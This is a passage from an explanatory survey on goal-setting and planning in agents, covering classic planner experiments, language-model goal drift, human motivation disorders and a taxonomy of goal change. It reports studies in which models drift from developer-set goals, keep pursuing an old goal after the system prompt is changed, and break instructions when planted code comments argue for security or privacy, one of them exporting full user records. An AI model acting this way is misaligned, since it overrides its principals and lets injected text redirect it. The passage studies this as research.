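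Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Her agents also had to buy fuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and they scored more for matching a tile's shape to its hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. More committed agents generally scored higher. The advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, then shrank again.

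Pollack attributed this pattern to two opposing effects. As the world changes faster, an agent gains more by not stopping to think, but it also loses more by ignoring a good opportunity. At the slowest rate of change, scores varied so much that the difference between the most and least committed agents could have been due to chance. At the fastest rate, both kinds of agent failed at nearly everything.

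In her experiments, commitment was never a disadvantage on average, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents could do better than committed ones when the world changed quickly. The override may explain some of the difference, since it let even a committed agent respond to an exceptional opportunity. In both studies, the researchers varied how often an agent reconsidered a decision but did not vary its goals or planner. The results therefore concern persistence, and give no reason to prefer a planner that shares a representation with its goals to one that doesn't.

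### Motivations inside and outside a planner

MADbot, short for Motivated And Goal Directed Robot, includes a source of goals, which BDI leaves out. Its goals come from motivations, most of which track some quantity such as battery charge. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* makes a rare direct comparison of two versions, one with the motivations outside the planner and one with them inside it.

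The task was a Mars rover mission on a small map of eight waypoints. The rover started with 100 units of charge and 30 units of free storage, and a science team asked it to photograph two objects. It also had five motivations that could lead to goals of its own. One of them, safety, produced a goal of reaching a safe state whenever an action failed. The other four tracked quantities:

| Motivation | What the rover tracks | Trigger | Resulting goal |
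|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge | Below 40 | Recharge |
| Acquire data | Time since its last panoramic photograph | Above 100 | Take another |
| Communicate data | Free storage | Below 10 | Send images to the lander |
| Relocalise | Distance since it last checked its position | Above 60 | Check its position |

In the explicit version, a separate component monitored these quantities. When one crossed its threshold, the component sent a goal to the planner, which revised the rover's plan. The planner had the map but no information about how much charge each action would use.

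In the implicit version, Coddington wrote the thresholds into the planner's model of the rover's actions. The planner could include a move only if the rover would still have at least 40 units of charge afterwards, and similar rules covered the other three motivations in the table. If a plan would break a rule, the planner had to add an action to prevent that, such as a visit to a charger. This is shared representation, because one model contained both the effects of the actions and the rover's needs.

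The explicit version could keep working after it had taken both photographs, because its motivations went on producing goals. But it could also run out of power. In Coddington's example, the rover reaches a charger with exactly 40 units left, which isn't below the threshold, so it drives on. It gets the goal of recharging only at the next waypoint, when it has 30 units left.

The rover could still turn back, which would use 10 units. However, the planner often put new goals at the end of the plan. In that case the rover would use 10 units to reach the next waypoint, 5 to take a photograph and 20 to return to the charger the way it came, a total of 35 units when it had only 30.

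Coddington gave the implicit version to three existing planners. One reported that there was no plan, and another ran for 30 minutes without finding one. The third, SGPlan, found a plan that respected every threshold but included unnecessary actions. The first two planners quickly found plans when she modelled only one or two of the motivations. SGPlan also failed when she removed one of the two chargers. The implicit version also had nothing to do once it had met the science team's requests, because its needs only constrained plans for other goals.

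The comparison was a demonstration on one map, without performance scores, and the two versions differed in more than where the motivations were. An engineer could keep the separate motivation component and still tell the planner how much charge each move uses, so that the planner could reject a route certain to flatten the battery. The risk of running flat is therefore a reason to give the planner better information, and only a weak argument against separate goal-setting. The implicit version's difficulties were partly due to the planners available, but they show that adding needs to a planner's model can make its search much harder.

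Coddington proposed a hybrid in which the planner would handle charge and position, since the rover can't recover from a flat battery and can't act effectively if it doesn't know where it is. The motivations for taking and sending photographs would stay outside the planner and generate goals, because a late photograph does little harm.

MADbot also had a motivation that produced no goals. It became stronger when the rover was busy with a long action and still had a long plan ahead, and it made the planner use the time to look for a better plan. This modulation also worked in the explicit version, so it is possible even when goals are kept outside the planner.

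### Forming a goal after a surprise

MADbot's motivations cover only the needs that its designers expected. **Goal-driven autonomy** is a method for agents that meet something unexpected. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha introduced it in 2010 with a program called ARTUE. If the hospital robot used the method, it would go through four steps:

1. Detect a discrepancy: the plan predicted that lift B would arrive within a minute, but it hasn't come after five.
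2. Explain it: the other lifts are also still, so the power may have failed in this wing.
3. Form a goal: check the pharmacy's refrigerator.
4. Manage its goals: decide whether the refrigerator should replace the current delivery or wait until afterwards.

The first step requires the planner's predictions, but a different process forms the new goal. The planner therefore supplies predictions as well as receiving goals, while goal-setting and planning remain separate.

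Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation against versions that lacked some of its components. The complete program did best, and they concluded that each component was necessary. These tests show that explaining surprises and forming new goals can help an agent, but they don't include an agent that does both inside its planner.

ARTUE's designers had to supply the knowledge that linked explanations to new goals. In *La VIDA*, Addison (2026) considers an agent whose goals have become invalid and that has little guidance on what to pursue next. She adds a human-like motivation system, so the agent looks for goals that are useful and fit its motivations. The motivations change gradually as the agent learns how its goals turn out.

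Addison found that the agent achieved more useful goals, on average, with the motivation system than without it. The test varied whether the agent had motivations, so it doesn't show how closely they should be tied to planning. It also doesn't show whether the agent's goals would stay stable. If experience keeps adjusting the motivations, an agent could choose more useful goals now and later have motivations its designers wouldn't have chosen.

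### Goals written in a prompt

A language-model agent can have goals in several places. A developer can write a goal into the prompt or the program that runs the model. The model's weights may also contain preferences learned in training. Many agents combine all three.

Most tests of persistence concern goals in the prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), was either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. The researchers arranged the stocks so that it couldn't do both. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal but no order to switch.

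Arike and colleagues measured goal drift by comparing each run under pressure with one without it. If the agent put 80 per cent of its available budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. After 30 simulated quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally the more capable models, both scored above 0.9 with the profit goal. A stronger prompt that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and spend its whole budget on it removed nearly all the drift.

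A harder test gave the agent a subgoal. The prompt told it to reduce emissions in the long run, but first to make profits until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It did occasionally fail to sell some of the profitable stocks that it no longer needed.

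The other models also drifted more because of what they failed to sell than because of what they bought. The hospital robot would make a similar mistake if it took the insulin to the right ward but left a cancelled parcel in its tray all day.

To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most drift scores fell well below those in the original test. Next they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own past replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests the agents were partly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most correlations were not statistically significant.

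These experiments varied the pressure, the wording of the prompt and the length of the task. Every agent had its goal, observations and past actions in one stream of text, so the scores measure how well agents kept to their goals with that arrangement. But if copying past actions is a major cause of drift, the arrangement may contribute to it, because those actions can compete with the goal.

### Newer models and borrowed histories

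Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on models released up to late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models showed no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. (The new study scored each quarter separately, so an agent could return to zero after a mistake, and its numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

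The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had moved away from its profit goal, then had them continue it for ten quarters. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Gemini generally drifted further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini were the only models that consistently returned to the assigned goal.

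A model could identify the right goal and still fail to act on it fully. When models took over a fund after a long phase spent on a temporary goal, most invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks the fund already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

In an experiment more relevant to retargeting, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. So even when a goal is stored in separate, editable text, the agent's history can lead it to keep pursuing the old goal after the text is changed.

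In tests by Menon and colleagues, a model's obedience to the system prompt was a poor guide to whether it resisted drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 was the next most obedient, although it had often drifted in the other tests, and the Gemini models mostly followed the user.

The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, agents had instructions to put insured patients first, while events and messages pushed them to treat the most severe cases first. All the newer models except Qwen3 largely recovered when they took over a drifting run in this simulation. It offered fewer choices than the trading simulation, and each experiment had only five runs.

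### Goals learned in training

A prompt may conflict with a model's trained preferences. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, using three models that wrote code for 12 requests in a row. A standing instruction favoured one value, such as efficiency, and comments in the code argued for a competing one, such as security. The researchers also swapped the two values and ran each version without the comments.

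In one experiment, the agent's instruction was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. When comments urged more security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more often as the work went on, and in every run by the ninth request. It resisted similar pressure in the other direction. GPT-5 mini also obeyed an instruction to keep personal data unaltered when there was no pressure, but almost always broke it when comments called for privacy.

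Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to drift towards privacy and security, but it rarely broke an instruction unless the code contained comments opposing that instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Under pressure, it exported full user records and explained in its messages that this was to preserve data.

Saebo and colleagues point out a risk in an agent's insistence on security, which people might otherwise welcome. Anyone who can add comments to the code could invent a security problem to make the agent ignore legitimate instructions. Their test varied whether the prompt agreed with the model's apparent values, so it tells us more about where goals are than the trading tests do. It suggests that a developer who writes a goal in the prompt is adding it to others already in the weights. The evidence comes from small programs and forced choices, with ten runs per condition. Some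 violations without pressure may have been simple mistakes, because a second check for deliberate violations didn't find them.

### Goals held by the surrounding program

A developer can also have ordinary code keep track of an agent's goals. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes goals, theories and actions, and a conventional program decides which to accept. The program also stores the plan, and the part of the agent that acts consults the plan at each step. Arjmandi ran the agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

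He then switched off the stored plan and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The rate at which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00. He ran three trials of each version on one game, and one of the trials without the stored plan produced no plan to measure against.

This is closer to a test of separation than the drift studies are, since it changes one part of the agent's structure. However, the result is less striking than it looks, because the version without a store was scored against a plan it never saw. The program worked out in the background what the plan would have been, so the agent was bound to depart from it unless it happened to choose the same steps. The agent could also be marked as abandoning the plan while it pursued the same goal in another way. No version of the agent completed a level in 52 runs, so the experiment can't show that keeping to the plan made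 it more successful.

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, use a second language model to monitor whether an agent is keeping to its goal. They call it "goal drift" when a subgoal crowds out the main task. For example, an agent needs an actress's name to answer a question, finds it in the first search, and then runs three more searches on the same film. Their steering agent reads the goal and the work so far, quickly judges whether to step in, and writes an intervention only when it seems worthwhile.

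Only the steering agent was trained; the working agent stayed unchanged. Across seven sets of questions, an untrained steering agent raised performance by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66, with fewer than one intervention per task on average. The trained version raised performance by 17.11 points when allowed to intervene as often as possible. In a team of five agents, the untrained version made results worse, while the trained version improved them by 5.34 points.

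So a separate supervisor with access to the goal helped little until it had learned when and how to intervene. The gains don't show the effect of separation alone, because the steering agent also added computation and training aimed at better answers. Some of its advice may have helped with the search even when the working agent was still pursuing its goal.

### Language models with desires

The agents in these tests got their main tasks from people. **Desire-Driven Autonomy** (D2A) instead gives a language model human-like desires, such as social contact, self-care and personal fulfilment. At each step, the agent assesses how well its situation satisfies these desires, proposes several activities and picks the one that suits them best. Its designers tested it in a text-based simulation of daily life and reported that it chose more reasonable activities than other language-model agents did.

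*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) accepts that D2A behaves coherently over long periods but criticises its needs as mostly reactive, like hunger, and too simple to represent human trade-offs. It proposes ValuePlanner, in which a language model weighs competing values and a symbolic planner works out how to act on them. This separates goal-setting from planning again, but the goal-setter is now a language model.

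Mikeda and Goertzel criticise D2A on different grounds, arguing that its desires are text in a prompt and don't come from lasting deficits like those in MicroPsi. They add that it has no separate modulators and doesn't learn from the results of its actions. On their description, D2A has an explicit motivational component but lacks most of the coupling they favour.

The D2A comparison mainly shows that a language model can plan a believable day around a set of desires. A believable day doesn't require the agent to keep any particular goal, and the other agents differed from D2A in several ways. To isolate the effect of modulation, researchers would need to compare two agents with the same model and desires. One agent's desires would only select the next activity, while the other's would also change how long the model planned and what it retrieved from memory.

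## Are choosing goals and planning for them separate in people?

After certain brain injuries, people do almost nothing on their own initiative. They may answer questions and solve problems when asked, then sit idle for hours. Neurologists call this **auto-activation deficit**, or athymhormia. It usually follows damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select and start actions. At first sight, these people can still plan but no longer generate their own goals.

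### People who stop starting things

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to begin work as early as three in the morning. After several small strokes, his memory and concentration were still good, and he did some of his teaching as a routine. But he could sit opposite his neurologist in silence until asked a question, answer it briefly and sensibly, and fall silent again. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he said nothing had been on his mind. He did not begin a conversation in seven years.

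A retired police officer of 64 never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his favourites. The parents of a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning left her on a bench in a village square one morning and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed where she was as the shade of her umbrella moved away. The police officer didn't report feeling sad, so depression is a poor explanation for his inactivity.

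The woman's doctors reported that their patients performed any activity correctly if someone stimulated them enough, but tended to stop when the stimulation ended. In other cases, even prompting sometimes fails.

A person might lose drive like this because they no longer value anything, or because valuing things no longer leads them to act. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, a study of dementia patients, makes the same distinction. *Disconnecting force from money* tested this distinction with 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, they squeezed a hand grip as hard as the researchers told them to. In the other, they could win various sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed.

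The two groups followed instructions equally well, and their sweat response to the money, a sign of emotional arousal, was also similar. But while the patients with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, those with auto-activation deficit didn't. They seem to have registered what the money was worth without adjusting their effort to it. A hospital robot with the same fault would rank insulin above post but never send either delivery to its planner. Squeezing a grip takes almost no planning, however, so the experiment doesn't show how well these patients plan.

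*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man with a normal IQ who had suffered strokes in part of the basal ganglia. He had lost his job and not got round to claiming unemployment benefit. In a task that called for a strategy, a light turned from amber to green, and the sooner KD then looked at a target, the more money he won. Looking before the green light cost him 10 pence. Because an eye movement takes about a fifth of a second to prepare, a player who wants a large reward has to start preparing before the light turns green and risk the fine.

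Healthy volunteers moved their eyes early in 42 per cent of trials, and more often as they gained experience. KD did so in only 8 per cent and showed no sign of learning. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, his early responses rose from 14 to 43 per cent over the session. Six volunteers who repeated the task without the drug hardly changed, so practice probably doesn't explain his improvement. KD was intelligent enough to find the better strategy but apparently didn't look for it until the reward mattered to him. In his case, weak motivation affected the search for a strategy as well as the decision to act.

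*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes the reverse pattern in LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. He woke from a coma with no initiative and what he called complete mental emptiness. Three years later he was choosing films and going shopping alone, and his scores for loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent since an examination 21 months earlier. But he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated, and did poorly on tests of planning and mental flexibility.

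Riveros and colleagues also list a patient who lost drive without such planning problems, and another who had planning problems without losing drive. These cases suggest that the two abilities depend on partly different circuits. But the cases are very few, and LD's injury was diffuse. The causes of auto-activation deficit range from strokes to a wasp sting, and some patients have several problems at once. For example, *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient with the deficit who also had planning difficulties and produced false memories.

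Normal test scores can also make a patient's planning look better than it is, because the examiner supplies the goal. On a card-sorting test in which he had to discover the rule himself, the professor hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. So some patients may be good at solving a problem they are given but poor at generating ideas, which is a large part of planning.

### How a new need reaches a plan

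In healthy animals, motivation and planning have to work together, and experimenters can test this by changing how much an animal wants something. A typical **outcome-devaluation** experiment has three steps:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it no longer wants them.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

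The rat gets no pellets in the third step, so it can't learn by pressing that they have lost their appeal. If it presses less from the start, it must be combining the pellets' current value with its knowledge that the lever produces them. People do something similar. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, people who have eaten their fill of one food rate its pleasantness as zero and stop working for it, but usually still want other foods.

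The connection is incomplete, however. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had before. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all without delivering food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did adjust their pressing.

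So a rat could be hungry and know which lever produced food, yet fail to combine the two until it had found out how good that food was when it was hungry. Psychologists call this discovery **incentive learning**. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* also reported it in mice and linked it to an area at the front of the brain, just above the eyes.

Even looking for food may take some learning. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, cite evidence that young rats ate too little to meet their needs the first time they went hungry, and learned to eat more over later meals. In another study, hungry rat pups didn't look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before, and thirsty pups didn't look for water unless they had drunk while thirsty before.

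These rats seem to plan with a stored value that can be out of date, like the hospital robot's after the engineers stopped penalising lateness.

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found a case in which a new need changed behavior immediately. Their rats learned that whenever a metal lever appeared, they would get an unpleasant taste as salty as the Dead Sea, and they came to find the lever repulsive. The experimenters then made the rats sodium-deficient for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, though they had only ever found intense saltiness disgusting.

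Successor features, which keep predictions separate from what they are worth, offer a simple way to picture this. Suppose the lever predicts one unit of saltiness, and saltiness has a weight of −5 for a rat with enough sodium and +5 for a rat without. When the rat runs short, the lever's value goes from −5 to +5 without any new learning. (Byrnes's brain-based design would work similarly, because its fixed part weighs a learned forecast of a salty taste against the body's present needs.)

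Balleine's rats had to press the lever to get food, while in the salt experiment the lever was only a signal. Perhaps a bodily need directly changes how attractive a signal is, but changes a deliberate action only after the animal has experienced the action's outcome in its new state.

Other findings with salt only partly support this division. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which rats short of sodium sought out and drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once come with salt, which fits the division. But according to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, such rats also do more of the actions that used to produce salt, even if they have never been short of it before. Salt may be a special case, because rats have an inborn appetite for it, whereas Balleine's foods were new to them.

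All of this evidence about new needs comes from rats and mice. People may not need the same experience, since someone can tell them that a food tastes better when they are hungry. The experiments also concern how needs set the value of a goal. They don't show that hunger changes how an animal searches through its options, as modulation requires.

### Before and after the choice

Human experiments have looked more closely at what happens when someone settles on a goal. In 1987, the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people think differently before and after they decide. Their **Rubicon model** takes its name from the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, which committed him to civil war. It has four phases:

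- before deciding, the person weighs how desirable and how feasible each goal is;
- after deciding, she plans when, where and how to act;
- she then acts;
- afterwards, she judges whether the result was worth it.

In one experiment, Heckhausen and Gollwitzer interrupted people who were either choosing between two tests or waiting to start the one they had chosen. Those still choosing had thought more about what each test offered and how well they might do, while those who had chosen had thought more about how to do the test.

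This means that goal-setting and planning happen at different times, but the same parts of the brain could still do both. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, discuss a study in which people also used different methods for each. They tended to choose goals based on what had brought rewards before, then used a model of the task to work out how to reach them. This saves effort, because a person who planned a route to every possible goal before choosing one might never finish.

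People can also become attached to a goal before they have put anything into it. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz asked adults and children to choose between two goals, and told them what each would require either before or after the choice. Those who found out afterwards tended to stick with the goal they had chosen. Nobody had spent any time or money yet, so the usual explanation, the **sunk-cost** effect (people keep going because of what they have already spent), can't apply here.

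O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, suggested that the brain judges value differently in two phases. In the goal-selection phase, it weighs costs and benefits carefully. In the goal-engaged phase, progress towards the chosen goal releases dopamine and outweighs most other considerations. A person might take a long time to decide which game to play, then spend hours on solitaire. She still forms a more balanced opinion in the background, but it mainly affects her next choice. For example, she may watch a bad film to the end and only then conclude it was a waste of time.

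This theory treats the phases as distinct but ties goals closely to plans. O'Reilly and colleagues define a goal as a pattern of brain activity that links a desired outcome, a way of recognising progress and a general plan of action, which makes it a kind of shared representation. The link isn't rigid, because people generally find it easier to change a plan than to give up the goal behind it.

They also argue that starting from a goal makes planning easier. Suppose a person can choose between ten actions at each of six steps. Planning forward, she has 10⁶, or a million, sequences to consider. If only two actions could lead to each stage she needs to reach, working backwards leaves 2⁶, or 64. The saving is smaller when many actions lead to the goal. A separate planner can also work backwards, so this is a reason to choose a goal before planning, not to merge the two processes.

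O'Reilly and colleagues built a computer model of the brain areas involved to show that the theory's principles could work together. Much of its motivation came from everyday life, including how absorbed O'Reilly's children became in their Lego. Later research also makes it harder to assign the two phases to different brain areas. The review *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* links both selecting a goal and engaging with it to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the front of the brain.

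### The fishing-net experiment

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, measured how firmly people stick to a goal when they would do better to drop it. Thirty volunteers played a game in which they filled nets with crab, fish or octopus and earned 25 pence for each full net. A net could hold only one kind of animal, so players had to empty it before switching to another. On each turn, they saw how much of each animal they could add. These amounts drifted gradually, but each also had a 10 per cent chance of jumping up and the same chance of jumping down.

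Suppose a net holds 40 units and a player has already put in 24 units of crab. The offer of crab then drops to 2 units a turn, while the offer of fish is 10. If the offers stay the same, she needs eight more turns to fill the net with crab but only four to start over and fill it with fish.

Holton and colleagues compared the players' choices with several models. The choices best matched a model that simulated many possible futures and chose the animal likely to fill the net soonest, so the players seemed to look ahead. But they kept going with their current goal for longer than the model would have, especially as the net filled up.

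They also paid more attention to that goal. In a separate session, the three animals appeared on a screen for half a second before each turn, and the players then clicked where each had been. They were faster and more accurate with the animal they were collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they pursued it. Their accuracy had no effect on their offers. Players with a larger accuracy advantage for that animal tended to persist more in the main game, with a correlation of 0.50.

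As a net filled, players responded less to changes in any of the offers, but their response to better alternatives faded faster than their response to a collapse in their own goal. This resembles modulation, since the goal a person is pursuing affects what information she uses in her next decision.

In the volunteers' brain scans, activity in the vmPFC tracked progress towards a full net even between decisions. People whose vmPFC activity tracked progress more strongly also tended to persist longer, with a correlation of 0.46. With only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.70.

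A correlation can't show that the region causes persistence, so Holton and colleagues had people with damage to various parts of the brain play the game. (The abstract reports 26 patients, but the results cover 23.) The five with damage to one part of the vmPFC were less inclined to persist too long. They filled a net in 0.76 fewer turns, on average, than the other patients, and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. Their choices were no more random, and the look-ahead model still described them best.

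These patients had apparently lost some of their commitment but could still plan. That supports the idea that the two are partly separate, though five patients is a small group. Losing some commitment was also bound to help in a game where most people have too much of it.

### Why stubbornness can pay

Outside the laboratory, sticking to a goal may be more useful than it looks. Holton and colleagues give three reasons in their review. One is that a settled decision saves further thought, a point Bratman made about intentions. Another is that it lets other people make plans. If someone decides in the morning to make lasagne, a housemate can buy the pasta on the way home without wondering whether the plan has changed.

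Commitment also protects a decision from temptation. People tend to discount future rewards **hyperbolically**, which means that a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. A simple formula for this is

present value = reward / (1 + delay)

Suppose a person values a takeaway at 4 and a home-cooked dinner at 10, but the dinner takes two hours longer. She discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the delay in hours. Ten hours before she could have the takeaway, its discounted value is 4 / 11 = 0.36 and the dinner's is 10 / 13 = 0.77, so she plans to cook. When she walks past the restaurant, the values are 4 for the takeaway and 10 / 3 = 3.3 for the dinner. If she reconsiders then, she buys the takeaway. A commitment to cooking keeps her to the choice she made in the morning.

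The third reason is that a concrete goal can motivate someone when the real benefit is too distant or vague to guide each action. A child who decides to build a tower of blocks practises useful skills, even if she knocks the tower down as soon as she finishes it.

People also need a way to notice when a goal is failing, since they shouldn't persist with every goal. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare progress on the current goal with a stored standard, such as the progress they expected. This takes less effort than watching every alternative, and it is consistent with players noticing a collapse in their own goal more than an improvement in another. It also resembles the policy of the committed Tileworld agents that replanned only when their target hole disappeared.

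Persisting too long can still do harm. People finish races with serious injuries and lose hours to a game to reach one more level. In a meta-analysis that Holton and colleagues cite, people who found it easier to let go of goals generally had less stress and better wellbeing. But among people at risk of depression, those who let go more easily had more symptoms. Apathy can involve persisting too long as well as giving up early. In one study, more apathetic people carried on too long with a sequence of actions, perhaps because stopping also takes initiative.

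The case for stubbornness is plausible but still mostly theoretical. If commitment is a good adaptation, people should commit more firmly when temptation is likely or information is hard to get, and less firmly when neither is true. Holton and colleagues list whether people can adjust this way as an open question.

### When a means becomes an end

People can stay committed to a goal after their original reason for it is gone. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them, which he called **functional autonomy**. One of his examples was a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and later became a rich banker. He no longer needed a sailor's wages, but he still longed for the sea. In the terms used for AI agents, going to sea had changed from a subgoal into a final goal.

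The philosopher Henry Sidgwick noticed a temporary version of this in sport. People may start a game of football to get some exercise or see their friends, but once they are playing they want to win. Holton and colleagues think this is useful because a player can work out what to do next more easily from the goal "get the ball into the goal" than from "be healthy". Wanting to win can also be harmful, for example if she plays on with an injury.

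A study of rats provides partial evidence for lasting autonomy. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats to press a lever for 2, 8 or 16 days, then devalued the reward. Only the 8-day group responded to the change. The simple account that actions start out goal-directed and become automatic with practice would explain the 16-day result but not the 2-day result.

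Even the later part of this pattern has been hard to reproduce in people. In five experiments published in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to turn people's goal-directed actions into habits with more training.

Allport also meant more than habit. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have no desire to press it. The banker would go to some trouble to get back to sea, such as looking for another ship if one were full. To show that a means has become an end, an experimenter would have to remove the original benefit and see whether the person finds new ways to pursue the means itself. Even then, a critic could say that the banker wants company or fresh air, and ruling out every such benefit would be very difficult.

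Chu and Schulz's results show that people value a goal more once they have chosen it, but only over the course of one experiment. Functional autonomy therefore describes something many people recognise in themselves well, but there is little direct evidence of how it happens or how common it is. NARS provides a clear mechanism for it in a machine, since its derived goals can outlive the goals they came from, but this isn't evidence of how it happens in people.

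### What carries over to machines

The human brain shows that an agent can be highly capable while its motives affect what it notices, remembers and tries. It doesn't show that this arrangement is necessary, because evolution was constrained by slow nerve cells, narrow attention and existing structures. An AI designer can choose differently, so each possible benefit of coupling needs its own argument.

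Engineers can often avoid the need for incentive learning. If they write the value of the charger as a function of battery level, the hospital robot doesn't have to run low to learn the value of charging. But if the robot learns its values from experience and always has a full battery during training, it could make the same mistake as Balleine's rats.

Machines also have to limit how much they compute, since no computer can plan for every goal. But a machine may be able to do this without neglecting its alternatives. A robot playing the fishing game could remember the location of all three animals perfectly, and a second processor could check for better offers while the first one planned. Commitment would still be useful when checking takes a lot of resources, or when people have made plans that depend on what the robot said it would do.

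A machine also doesn't have to discount rewards hyperbolically. Most reinforcement-learning agents use a constant discount factor. With a factor of 0.8 an hour, the takeaway is worth 4 at the restaurant door and the dinner is worth 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. Ten hours earlier, both values are smaller by the same proportion, so the agent prefers the dinner at both times. It doesn't need commitment to protect it from this kind of temptation, but it may still need protection from other interference, such as the emails that led simulated fund managers away from their assigned goal.

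Patients with auto-activation deficit are a poor guide to how a machine without its own motives would behave. A hospital might be happy with a robot that waits for instructions. Rewards offered by someone else no longer motivated KD to look for a better strategy, but a planner given a score to maximise with each request will search for the best plan it can find, whether or not it has needs of its own.

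Motivating an agent with intermediate goals is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. It is also where a means could most easily become an end. If engineers reward the hospital robot for each visit to the lift lobby, it may learn to walk in and out of the lobby all day. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a score, Φ, and adds a bonus for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

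bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the discount factor γ is 1 and Φ rises by 1 for each corridor nearer the ward, the robot gains 1 for each corridor it advances and loses 1 for each it retreats, so a trip to the lobby and back earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best, so they can guide the robot without adding a new final goal to its reward function. But an agent can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, like the one that kept collecting useless keys.

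## Which arrangement keeps an agent's goals from changing?

An agent that starts with the right final goal may not keep it. Learning can change what the agent values or how it interprets its goal, and an agent that can edit its own code could replace the goal. Locking the goal in a separate store that learning can't reach, a common proposal, prevents only some of these changes.

### Four ways for a goal to change

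Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, sorted changes of goal into four kinds:

- motivation drift: through learning, the agent comes to value different things, like a person who learns to like mushrooms;
- representation drift: the agent's values stay the same but it learns to see the world differently, like someone who decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection;
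- motivation hacking: the agent deliberately edits its motivation system so that its goals are easier to reach;
- representation hacking: the agent deliberately changes what it perceives or believes so that its goals seem to be fulfilled, for instance by simulating rabbits instead of looking after real ones.

A locked store blocks motivation drift. People's values drift partly because a means can become an end, as money does. Herd and colleagues would prevent this and make the agent predict the whole chain of consequences each time. The hospital robot would then value the lift lobby only while its current plan led from the lobby to a delivery.

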